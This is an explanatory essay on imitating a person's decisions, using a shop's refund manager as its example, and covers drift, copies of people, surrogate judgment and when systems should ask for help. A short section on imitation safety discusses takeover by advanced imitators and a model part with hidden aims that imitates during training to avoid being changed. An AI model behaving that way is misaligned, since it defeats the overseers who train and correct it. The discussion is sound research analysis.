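To choose the weights, the shop needs to know whether the manager's judgment has changed. If she refuses 40% of late claims in June and 60% in January, she may have become stricter, or more of the January claims may be doubtful. To find out which, the shop could show her some of the June requests again, allowing for the fact that she sometimes reverses herself within a week. If she repeats her ruling on 80% of requests after a week but only 65% after a year, the 15-point drop suggests that her judgment has changed.

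*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) followed individuals similarly. Participants chose between pairs of patients in up to ten sessions of 60 scenarios each. Six scenarios appeared in every session, and in the second of the paper's two studies they appeared twice per session. Differences between a person's answers to the same scenario within a session are mostly noise, while any additional differences between sessions may reflect a change in the person or their mood. The researchers also varied the order of the patients and their features to make repeated scenarios harder to recognize.

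Longer records let researchers test whether a model can follow people as they change. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used a study in which the same Americans answered questions on up to 16 occasions during the pandemic, between April 2020 and January 2021. It tested whether giving a twin the date and some context improves its predictions. The shop could likewise add the date and current events, such as a supplier's recall, to each request.

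A system can also check for change while it runs. DAgger assumes that the expert's policy stays the same. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a range around each prediction that adjusts to the expert's answers. Suppose the copy predicts that the manager will refund 50% of the price of scratched pans, give or take 10 percentage points. When her ruling falls outside the range, the system widens it by 9 points on either side, and when her ruling falls inside, the system narrows it by 1 point on either side. The width settles where about one ruling in ten falls outside the range.

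If she starts refunding 80%, the range widens to 37 points either way after three rulings, so the shop can see that the old predictions are no longer reliable. The system also asks for more rulings when the range is wide. If it receives her rulings on only a fifth of requests, it makes each adjustment five times as large to make up for the missing rulings.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had learned to wipe along a straight line. When the person switched to a zigzag, the robot asked for more help than one using an older method, and it learned the new movement faster. But the guarantee holds only on average over the long run. If a refund system is right about scratched pans often enough, that average could hide a change in how the manager treats grinders.

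### What a language model does without personal evidence

A language model can still make predictions about situations the log does not cover. If the shop starts offering repairs, for example, the model has already learned from its general training how people handle them, so it can predict what someone like the manager would do.

As a rough model, suppose general knowledge counts as much as 20 of her rulings. If other managers refuse 30% of a certain kind of claim and she has refused eight out of ten, the prediction is (20 × 0.3 + 8)/30, or about 47%. Without any rulings from her, the prediction is 30%, which is a sensible guess but is based only on what other managers do.

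The reply can still sound like her, because all 1,000 rulings show how she writes, even if none shows what she thinks about repairs. A customer might receive a refusal with her usual greeting and her blunt explanation of the rule, even though the decision came from other managers' habits. Her colleagues might not notice either, because they would recognize her style.

Several studies have found models falling back on typical behavior. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins rely heavily on demographics, and Di Cursi and colleagues show how average accuracy can hide the problem. In their personality test with Facebook posts, GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two smaller models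 that had no information about the person had a slightly lower average error than GPT-4, at 0.47.

Models may also fall back on behavior that isn't typical of anyone. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real records of online behavior. Real users responded positively less than 10% of the time, and models including Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40–60%. The simulated users were also too similar to each other. If the same tendency appeared at a refund desk, a model imitating a strict manager would be too generous on requests her past rulings didn't cover.

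### How to test for this

If predictions of the manager's rulings get worse when her log is replaced with someone else's, the cause may be a change of topic, because another person's history usually covers different topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between a user's own history and a random user's.

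Their fairer comparisons gave smaller gains. A user's own history added 2.3 percentage points over a model trained without any history. Removing the history only at test time made the gain look like 4.8 points, perhaps because that model had learned to rely on the history. A user's own history added 3.2 points over a similar user's for people in the training data, but only 0.65 points for new people, too little to be sure the advantage was real.

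The shop could test for fallback by adapting the earlier comparison of the manager's copy with a general model and a copy of another manager. It would remove every request about knives from the training data and choose a second manager who sells similar goods. If the manager's copy predicted her actual rulings on knives no better than the other two models did, its knife rulings wouldn't reflect her own judgment.

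The shop should test the style separately. It could ask staff to pick out the manager's replies from a mixture of hers and the copy's, once for knives and once for goods in the log. If the copy's replies were equally convincing in both cases but its rulings were much less accurate for knives, staff couldn't tell from the wording when the copy was guessing. Even this test would probably be too easy, because the manager's rulings on graters and scissors are some guide to knives, while a really new product or fraud may resemble nothing in the log.

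## Would a perfect copy of one person be good enough?

Suppose the shop solves every problem described so far. For any request, even one about a product the manager has never seen, its copy of the manager gives each ruling exactly as often as she would. The shop still has to decide whether it wants such a copy.

### Why copy a person instead of setting a goal?

The main alternative to copying a person is to give a system a goal and let it find the best strategy. If the shop told a system to maximize next year's earnings, the system might learn to refuse customers who rarely complain or who were about to stop ordering anyway. The shop would have to foresee every such tactic to forbid it. The manager doesn't treat customers like that, so a perfect copy of her wouldn't either, and nobody has to write down a goal. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that the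 main advantage of such a "copycat" is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do".

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use similar reasoning to argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

- No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
- Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
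- An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.

A system that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from any human, so it would be a very bad imitation. Under the third premise, an imitation that bad is unlikely.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives it some mathematical support, with error bounds for an imitator whose environment never resets. But Krueger, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that a model that imitates human decisions well has probably learned to plan. It might then plan optimally rather than as a human would, since optimal planning can be simpler to describe. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is visibly imperfect and a model has to fit all of its training data, so a capable model would learn how human planning differs from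 optimal planning.

Another worry is that part of the model could have aims of its own, imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and pursue those aims later. Cohen and Hutter answer that training should gradually remove such a part, because a fixed instruction to imitate would make the model just as accurate. They concede that this depends on how the model is built and isn't a "knockdown argument".

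The argument also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Companies usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, so it only partly applies to a refund system built on one. A refund system also has to meet a much higher standard than not causing extinction. The admissions program at St George's met that standard, but it still rejected applicants because of their surnames.

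### What she does and what she would approve of

A perfect copy of the manager's ordinary rulings reproduces her biases. After ten minutes' thought, she would offer the customer in entry 412 a replacement, but the copy usually refuses one.

One defense of a copy is that it would treat customers no worse than the manager already does. The shop can also check the copy against a log of her decisions, whereas it has no record of what she would have decided with more time. This defense is reasonable if the only alternative is the manager on a busy Friday, but weaker if the shop could build a system that follows her considered judgment.

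Christiano proposes such a system in *Approval directed agents*. The system estimates how highly a person would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In entry 412, the estimates might be 0.3 for refusing, 0.8 for a replacement, 0.6 for store credit and 0.5 for a full refund, so the system would offer a replacement. Because the ratings are predictions, the manager doesn't have to rate each request herself, and the system can assume that she has hours to think, assistants to help her and the benefit of hindsight.

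The rating scale has to reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose a claim is 70% likely to be genuine, and the system predicts that the manager will know whether it is genuine when she rates the decision. As in an earlier example, she considers a wrong approval four times as bad as a wrong refusal, so she would want the system to approve only claims at least 80% likely to be genuine.

| How she rates | Expected rating for approving | Expected rating for refusing | The system |
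|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right ruling, 0 for the wrong one | 0.70 | 0.30 | Approves |
| 1 for the right ruling, 0.75 for a wrong refusal, 0 for a wrong approval | 0.70 | 0.825 | Refuses |

Only the second way of rating gives the decision she wants. Christiano makes the same point with a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. If the person rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the system drives across the bridge.

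Christiano expects approval-directed systems to cope fairly well with mistakes in their design. If the manager rated actions carelessly, the system would make careless decisions, but it wouldn't pursue a wrong goal at her expense. But a system that searches for the highest rating may find actions she would overrate, such as a refusal worded so well that she doesn't notice it is unfair. *In defense of maximization* suggests giving the person AI help, for example by having two systems argue for different actions while the person judges.

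Very long reflection could also change what the manager cares about, so Christiano prefers to predict what someone would say after reflecting for a few hours under normal conditions. The shop's log contains no carefully considered ratings, so the shop would first have to collect some from her.

### What she doesn't know

If the manager can't recognize an AI-generated photo of a cracked grinder, her copy will pay for the grinder too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it imitates. (Removing random slips and combining several people's knowledge can help, as we saw earlier.)

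That paper proposes predicting what people would do under conditions that haven't occurred. The shop could use its model to predict how the manager would rule if an expert on fake photos had just briefed her. These rulings might be better than any in her log, though each would still be one that some possible human could make. They would also be hard to check, because she has never ruled after such a briefing.

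An approval-directed system is also limited by the person's judgment, because it takes only actions that it predicts she would rate highly. It can't use a good idea that she wouldn't recognize as good even after long thought.

A system that pursues a goal could outperform the manager. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) studies a cautious agent that learns from a human mentor and eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor. The paper argues that the agent could do much better than some mentors, but supports this only with informal arguments and a toy example. To outperform the manager, a system has to make some decisions that she wouldn't make, so the shop would lose part of the assurance that made copying attractive.

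### When the system has different abilities

Christiano's main objection to copying is that a machine often can't do exactly what a person does. In his example, a person successfully stacks blocks 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5% of the time. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over just as the person does.

A robot that always knocks the pile over matches the person in one trial out of 20, while a robot that stacks slowly never does, because the person never stacks slowly. By several natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time, even though we want the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

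The same could happen with refunds. Suppose the manager phones the courier about nine in ten disputed claims and refuses the rest without checking. A system that can't make phone calls could match her only by refusing claims without checking. The shop would prefer it to email the courier and wait for an answer, even though she never does that.

A system can also have abilities that the person lacks. If looking up a customer's other claims takes the manager ten minutes, it makes sense only when a lot of money is at stake. A system could look up each customer's claims in a second, but a faithful copy of the manager would still skip most of these lookups.

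Christiano suggests copying a person who works with AI tools. The shop could give the manager a tool that automatically shows her each customer's history, let her decide cases with it for a few months, and train the copy on those rulings. This would probably work for a simple tool, but every important new tool would require new rulings.

Christiano concludes that we don't get a guarantee that a copy will do only what the person would do, and that we shouldn't want one. An inexact copy's behavior depends on how it approximates the person. He falls back on maximizing something, such as an inferred reward or a rater's score, so the shop would again have to worry about choosing the wrong thing to maximize.

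### One manager's habit and a million requests

The manager decides 500 requests a year. Suppose 25 of them mention travelling, and she wrongly refuses 15 of those because she distrusts travellers. A colleague might notice and say something. Suppose a software company then copies her and sells the copy to 2,000 shops, which together receive a million requests a year. At the same rate, the copy wrongly refuses 30,000 requests, and in effect the shops have a policy against people who travel.

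Copying her can be worse than employing 2,000 managers, even though her error rate hasn't changed. To compare the two, suppose each manager has a 5% chance of having this habit.

| Who decides | Wrong refusals in a year | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate managers | Almost always close to 1,500, from about 100 shops | 1,500 |
| Copies of one manager | 95% chance of none, 5% chance of 30,000 | 1,500 |

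The average is the same, but the risk is very different. With separate managers, a traveller refused at one shop can expect fair treatment at most others. If every shop uses the same copy, the traveller may meet the same distrust everywhere. Fraud also becomes more profitable, because a trick that works on one copy works in 2,000 shops.

One advantage of the copy is that its scale makes a habit easier to detect and correct. Fifteen refusals could be a coincidence, but 30,000 form a clear pattern, and one update could correct the habit in every shop. The company could also examine the manager's rulings carefully before copying her, which it could hardly do for 2,000 people. But someone has to think of comparing travellers with other customers and know that the refusals were wrong. If each shop sees only its own 15 refusals, nobody may be able to see the pattern.

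Some of her decisions may also be good individually but bad as policies. She might refund a customer long after the deadline because his letter moved her, knowing that such letters are rare. If 2,000 shops reliably gave refunds for moving letters, they would soon receive many more. A perfect copy could in principle stop giving these refunds when she would, but she has never had to decide when to stop. Deciding a million requests a year would be unusual for any manager, and a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the more general worry that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them may not be either.

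### Whose decision is it?

Even if the copy refuses a customer exactly as the manager would have, she didn't make that decision. If a colleague correctly guesses that she will approve someone's leave, the leave isn't approved until she or someone else with the authority approves it. Likewise, a system gets its authority from whoever delegates the decision to it, not from how well it predicts.

That authority has limits. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent acting for a project manager after engineers find a serious defect. The agent may postpone the internal launch and update the schedule, but it can't overrule the engineers or change what the sales team promised a customer, because the project manager couldn't do either alone. Similarly, if the refund manager needs the owner's consent for refunds above €500, her copy needs it too, even if it can predict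 that the owner would agree.

*The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2024) proposes conditions under which it is permissible to create and use a digital copy of someone. That person must give informed consent to the copy's creation and continuing use, and the copy must do at least some good. Other people must know that they are dealing with a copy, and someone must take appropriate steps to reduce the risks. There must also be no reason to think that the situation requires the real person.

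The shop could meet some of these conditions easily. Customers waiting for €180 don't usually need the manager herself, though someone injured by a faulty blender might reasonably expect her to apologize in person. The shop should leave her signature off replies she didn't write. Consent is harder because an employee may feel unable to refuse, and it has to be ongoing. If she left for a competitor and withdrew her consent, the shop would no longer meet the conditions, even if it owned the log.

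Danaher and Nyholm think the risks are significant and hard to reduce appropriately. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, argue for treating such copies as tools for specific contexts and judging them by harm and proportionality. On that view, consent to a copy that decides refunds wouldn't settle whether the shop may also use it to decide which staff to promote.

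It is still unclear who should be responsible for a wrong refusal. The manager can fairly be held responsible for rulings she made, and for reviewing the copy if she agreed to do so and had enough time. But if the shop blames her for refusals she never saw, she bears the risk of a system she doesn't control. It seems fairer to hold the shop responsible for those, since it chose to use the copy and can switch it off. Wu, Ma and colleagues recommend audit trails, a right to revoke the delegation, and insurance that pays for specified failures. Insurance can repay €180 only after someone finds out that the refusal was wrong.

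Customers can therefore reasonably expect a way to appeal. But if the copy is perfect, an appeal to the manager on another busy Friday may achieve little, because for requests like entry 412 she would refuse again 70% of the time. An appeal helps more if she takes the ten quiet minutes she didn't have before, if the customer supplies new evidence, or if someone else decides.

### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

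In medicine, predicting what a person would have decided is already an accepted way to decide for them. When patients can't decide for themselves and have left no instructions, a relative or other surrogate often chooses for them. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that following that decision is right.

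The moral claim is plausible because the treatment concerns the patient's own body and life. It is much weaker for refunds, where the manager decides about other people's money. If she would have unfairly refused an honest customer, respect for her is no reason to refuse him. The case for copying someone is therefore stronger when the decisions mainly affect that person, such as which invitations to accept or which personal data to share.

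Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

A model can do about as well. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used more information about the individual's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. Since demographics alone were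 enough to outperform a partner, the result doesn't show that a model needs to know the individual well to do so. The 70.6% and the 68% also come from different people and questions, so we can't conclude much from the gap between them.

Builders of these systems also have to choose what to predict. On a BMJ blog, a team planning a resuscitation predictor says it wondered whether to train it on patients' actual resuscitation status or the status they would have wanted. Hospital records contain the actual status, just as the refund log contains the manager's ordinary rulings.

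Some critics object that even an accurate prediction from demographics fails to respect a patient's autonomy, because it relies on what similar people want instead of the patient's own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires.

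Personal data may not be enough, because patients can also care about how others decide for them. Someone might want her husband to choose even if he is likely to guess her wishes wrong. Earp and colleagues suggest predicting this preference too. But if she wants her husband to decide because she trusts him, a better prediction of her treatment wishes is no reason to overrule him.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a later defense of the proposal, says that in most contexts the predictor should inform surrogates and doctors rather than decide alone. It also welcomes a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style to let the model draft instructions for future treatment while the person can still correct and approve them. Once approved, the instructions would be the person's own decision rather than a prediction. The refund manager could likewise correct and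 approve a draft of the rules her copy will follow.

An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, so Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on hypothetical choices by people who can still answer. But the shop can ask its manager about a real request. Christiano would have a system sometimes consult the real person on high-stakes decisions even when it predicts the answer correctly, so that it also asks when it is confident but wrong.

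## When should the system ask the person instead of imitating?

A question costs the manager time, and a wrong guess costs the shop or a customer money. Let p be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, C the cost of that mistake, and a the cost of asking. Guessing costs pC on average, so the system should ask when

pC > a, or equivalently p > a/C

Suppose a question takes €2 worth of the manager's time. If a wrong refund costs €40, the system should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5%. If a wrong refund costs €2,000, it should ask whenever that chance is above 0.1%. A system with a 1% chance of error should therefore decide alone when a mistake costs €40 and ask when it costs €2,000.

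This assumes her answer is right. If she answers in a hurry and is wrong 3% of the time, asking only lowers the chance of a mistake from p to 3%, and the threshold for the €40 request rises to 8%.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, approval and refusal need different confidence thresholds. If a wrong approval costs €160 and a wrong refusal €40, the system should approve without asking only when it is at least 98.75% sure that approval is right. It can refuse without asking when it is at least 95% sure that refusal is right.

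### What belongs in the costs

A mistake costs less if someone can undo it. If the system wrongly refuses a refund and the manager notices the next morning, an apology and a late payment may be enough, but cash paid to a fraudster can't be recovered. Suppose the shop holds every €2,000 payment for two days and lists it in a summary, and the manager catches 90% of the mistakes there. If each caught mistake costs €5, the average mistake costs 0.9 × €5 + 0.1 × €2,000, or about €205, and the threshold for asking rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If she doesn't read the summary, the threshold stays at 0.1%.

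An answer can also help with later requests. Suppose the system is 96% sure how she would rule on an air fryer that smells, and a mistake costs €40. The expected loss is €1.60, so a €2 question isn't worth asking for this request alone. But if 50 more such complaints are coming, and the system would repeat any mistake on all of them, the total expected loss is about €82. If V is the expected savings on later requests, the system should ask when pC + V > a. V is close to zero when the doubt concerns only one customer's story.

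The downside of asking also depends on how often the system asks. Anthropic's test showed that people pay less attention after many prompts, so an unnecessary question may worsen their answers to necessary ones.

### How much can 1,000 rulings show?

To use the rule, the shop has to know p, the copy's true error rate. Suppose it tests the copy on 1,000 independent rulings not used in training, and the copy gets every one right. The chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test still allows an error rate up to that level (a 95% bound).

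At an error rate of 0.3%, the expected loss is 12 cents if a mistake costs €40, far below the cost of a question. If a mistake costs €2,000, the expected loss is €6, so the system should ask. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a best guess instead of a cautious bound, estimates the error rate at 1/1,002, almost exactly the 0.1% threshold.

| Cost of a mistake | Ask above | Error-free tests needed to show that the error rate is below this |
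|---|---|---|
| €40 | 5% | 59 |
| €200 | 1% | 299 |
| €2,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The manager makes 500 rulings a year, so collecting enough for the last row would take six years and leave none for training. The problem is worse for expensive goods, because few of her rulings concern them. If only 20 of the 1,000 were €2,000 requests and the system got all 20 right, its error rate on such requests could still be as high as 14%. A perfect score is also unlikely, because she sometimes reverses her own rulings.

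Even the high-confidence predictions of Wu and colleagues' permission model were right only 94.4% of the time, which isn't quite accurate enough when a mistake costs €40. The shop needs a rule based on stakes as well as confidence. For example, the system could ask the manager about every irreversible payment above €500, even when its confidence is high.

### Three reasons for doubt

Suppose the copy gives entry 412 a 50% chance of refusal. This could mean three different things.

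| Source of the doubt | What the predictions look like | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | 5% refusal if the courier broke the grinder, 95% if the customer did | The courier |
| The manager's view | One plausible copy gives 5%, another gives 95% | The manager |
| She would be torn | Every plausible copy gives 50%, even with all the facts | The manager, but only for this request |

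A system that uses only the 50% prediction might ask the manager to say who broke the grinder, which she doesn't know. To check whether the uncertainty comes from the facts, the system can predict her ruling twice, once for each version of events. If the two predictions differ, it should contact the courier or ask the customer for another photo.

If the person would be torn over a request, her answer is weak evidence of how she would decide the next one, and she might answer differently tomorrow. When she is torn because either ruling would be fine, the system can pick one, since a mistake would do almost no harm. When both possible mistakes are serious, she should decide, preferably when she isn't rushed.

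### Chow's rule

The oldest formal method is Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and asking carries a penalty of c. The system makes the most likely decision if its probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise asks. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two options and c = 0.2. At the refund desk, the system would approve a refund if the probability that the person would approve it is above 80%, refuse if it is below 20%, and otherwise ask. The paper also notes that the system doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it is on.

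The cost c can differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If asking a question costs €2, c is 2/40 = 0.05 for the €40 request and 2/2,000 = 0.001 for the €2,000 request, which gives the same thresholds as before.

No other rule has a lower expected cost, provided the probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. The shop can still check *calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. It could collect the requests on which the copy was about 95% confident and count how many the copy got right. A few hundred requests are enough for a rough check at 95%, but checking a claim of 99.9% takes thousands.

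### Learning when the person will do better

Chow's rule doesn't account for how good the person is at each kind of case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a system to predict the right answer and to decide when an expert should answer instead. Each training example contains the case, the right answer and the expert's answer. If asking carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the expert's answer is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer.

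One method treats "defer" as one more answer. In each example, training rewards the model for giving probability to the right answer and, if the expert was right, for giving probability to "defer" too. Suppose that for some type of claim, approval is right 70% of the time and the manager rules correctly 90% of the time. An ideally trained model would give "approve" 0.37, "refuse" 0.16 and "defer" 0.47. (These are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, each divided by their sum, 1.9.) Because "defer" has the highest probability, the system would pass these claims to her. It can learn that she does well on disputed deliveries without knowing that she phones the courier.

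Training the model and the deferral rule together also helps when the model is too simple to handle every case. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple classifier trained separately is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group while the rule sends the larger group to the expert.

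With enough data and a flexible enough model, the method is guaranteed to find the best possible rule. But the data must include right answers, and the refund log has only the manager's rulings. If the shop treats her rulings as the right answers, she is right by definition, so the system should always defer unless asking her carries a penalty, in which case the method reduces to Chow's rule. To get more from the method, the shop would need an independent standard, such as inspections of returned goods or rulings she has made with plenty of time.

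The expert's accuracy may also change, for example when a queue builds up. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends deferral to experts who vary.

### Asking when several copies disagree

The shop could also train five copies of the system, each on a different random part of the log, and ask the manager when the copies disagree. They tend to guess differently where the log contains little evidence, so disagreement suggests that the log doesn't make her view clear. In 2019, Menda and others built a robot controller that handed control to the expert when its models disagreed enough, and found that this made imitation more robust.

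A related method by Hoque and others uses two thresholds to reduce interruptions. The system starts asking when its estimated error rises above the higher threshold and continues until the estimate falls below the lower one. It asks more questions in total but groups them together, which might suit a manager who would rather answer ten questions in one sitting than one every half hour.

Checking for disagreement is not guaranteed to catch errors, because all the copies can be wrong in the same way. If the log contains no forged photos, all five may approve a forged photo with high confidence. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this approach that asked a language model the same question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. In some situations the model never chose the right option, so the method gave that option a probability of zero.

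### Conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues' own system, KnowNo, uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a list of options with a known chance of including the right one. With 99 rulings held back from training and a target of 90%, the refund system would work like this:

1. For each of the 99 requests, record the probability that the copy gave to the manager's actual ruling.
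2. Find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 0.25.
3. For a new request, keep every ruling to which the copy gives at least 0.25.
4. If exactly one ruling remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the manager.

With N held-back cases and an allowed error rate ε, the method scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The cutoff is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th lowest score. The list contains the right answer at least 1 − ε of the time, however bad the model is, but a worse model produces longer lists and more questions. On a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help 67% of the time with the language model PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, but it met its target with both.

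In another experiment, a robot arm sorted food on a table according to a person's partly unstated preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the held-back ones, the person answers correctly, and the system's description of the situation is accurate. A new kind of fraud, for example, violates the first condition.

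The guarantee is also an average over all requests. For requests like entry 412, the copy gives refusal a 70% probability and no other ruling more than 15%. With a cutoff of 0.25, only refusal stays on the list, so the system would refuse without asking, although the manager would rule differently 30% of the time. A 95% guarantee could still hold if the system got every €2,000 request wrong, provided those were 2% of the total.

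The shop could run the method separately on expensive requests, but with N held-back cases, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). That is 4.8% for 20 cases, and reaching 0.1% takes 999 cases. If the shop requires a lower error rate than the data can support, the method keeps every option and the system asks the person every time, which is the right behavior for a €2,000 request.

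### An imitator that asks less and less

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda) keeps learning while it works, and it asks the person when its plausible models of them make different predictions.

1. It starts with a list of policies that the person might follow, and gives each a weight.
2. Whenever the person decides something, it raises the weights of the policies that predicted the decision well.
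3. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps those that it still takes seriously. A policy stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more policies and makes the imitator more cautious.
4. For each possible decision, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining policy gives.
5. It makes each decision with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to decide.

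Suppose two policies for the manager remain plausible. For a certain kind of request, one refuses 70% of the time, replaces 20% and gives credit 10%, while the other refuses 40%, replaces 50% and gives credit 10%. The system takes each action at the lower of the two rates, so it refuses 40% of the time, replaces 20%, gives credit 10%, and asks her the remaining 30%. If both policies refused half of these requests and replaced the other half, the lower rates would add up to 100% and the system would never ask. It therefore asks when the plausible policies disagree about what she would do, but not merely because she would be torn.

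Let w be the starting weight of the person's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that policy always stays among those the imitator takes seriously. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and there are A possible decisions, then

expected total of θ³ over all steps ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because the total is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink toward zero. But the bound is too large to limit questions in practice. With four rulings, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, there is a 99% probability that the true policy always stays on the list, and the right-hand side is about 10²⁰. The theorem would therefore allow the system to ask about every request a shop will ever receive.

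It did much better in a toy example, where the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The imitator started with about half a million possible policies and ran for 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. It asked about 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

Another theorem limits the chance of events that would have been very unlikely with the person in charge, but that limit falls only slowly as the events get rarer. The theorem also assumes that customers react to a decision the same way whoever made it, which isn't true of fraudsters who try harder when they know they are dealing with a machine. All the results require the person's true policy to be on the starting list, and choosing α well requires a good estimate of w.

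The imitator would copy the manager's distrust of customers who mention travelling. If every plausible policy included this distrust, the imitator would have no reason to ask about it.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreparable mistakes. A low average error rate isn't enough here, because if each decision carries a 0.1% risk of an irreparable mistake, 1,000 decisions carry a 63% risk of at least one. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the gap between the system's total risk and a human mentor's to approach zero as the number of decisions grows, while the share of decisions on which the system asks for help also approaches zero.

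They first prove that, in the worst case, any system that asks about a vanishing share of decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the system choose in the others. If there are many more regions than questions, the system has to guess in most of them.

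With further assumptions, a fairly simple method works. The system learns the mentor's policy from her answers, including answers to some questions it asks at random. Before acting on its own, it finds the most similar earlier situation in which she took the action it now proposes. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks her.

The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. A forged photo may look almost identical to a genuine one, so the assumption fails unless the system's measure of similarity distinguishes them. The mentor's policy must also be fixed and belong to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes did no lasting harm. The refund manager doesn't meet these conditions, because she changes her mind and nobody knows which class her policy belongs to.

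For T decisions, each described by n numbers, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), lowers the exponent to (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The figures below apply both bounds to a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

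| Numbers describing each decision | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 13, as in the programming assistant Hedwig | 774,000 | 611,000 |

These are worst cases, and a real system might ask much less. But they show that a system can be guaranteed to become independent eventually and still ask about most decisions for years.

The follow-up also covers systems that must achieve a goal as well as avoid disaster. It proves that, under similar assumptions, a system can eventually perform nearly as well as its mentor in a world that never resets, while asking less and less often. The proof is for a system that starts with no prior knowledge. Plaut and colleagues leave to future work the case where the system starts with an existing log, as it would in the kitchen shop.

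In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had already built a more practical version for simulated robots. Their system learns to recognize and avoid situations it can't get out of, such as having pushed an object off the table, and asks for help if it ends up in one. Asking afterwards works in training, where a person can put the object back, but the refund system would have to ask before it paid.

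### Do current agents ask at the right moments?

Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language-model agents are bad at judging when to ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflict between two records, so the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

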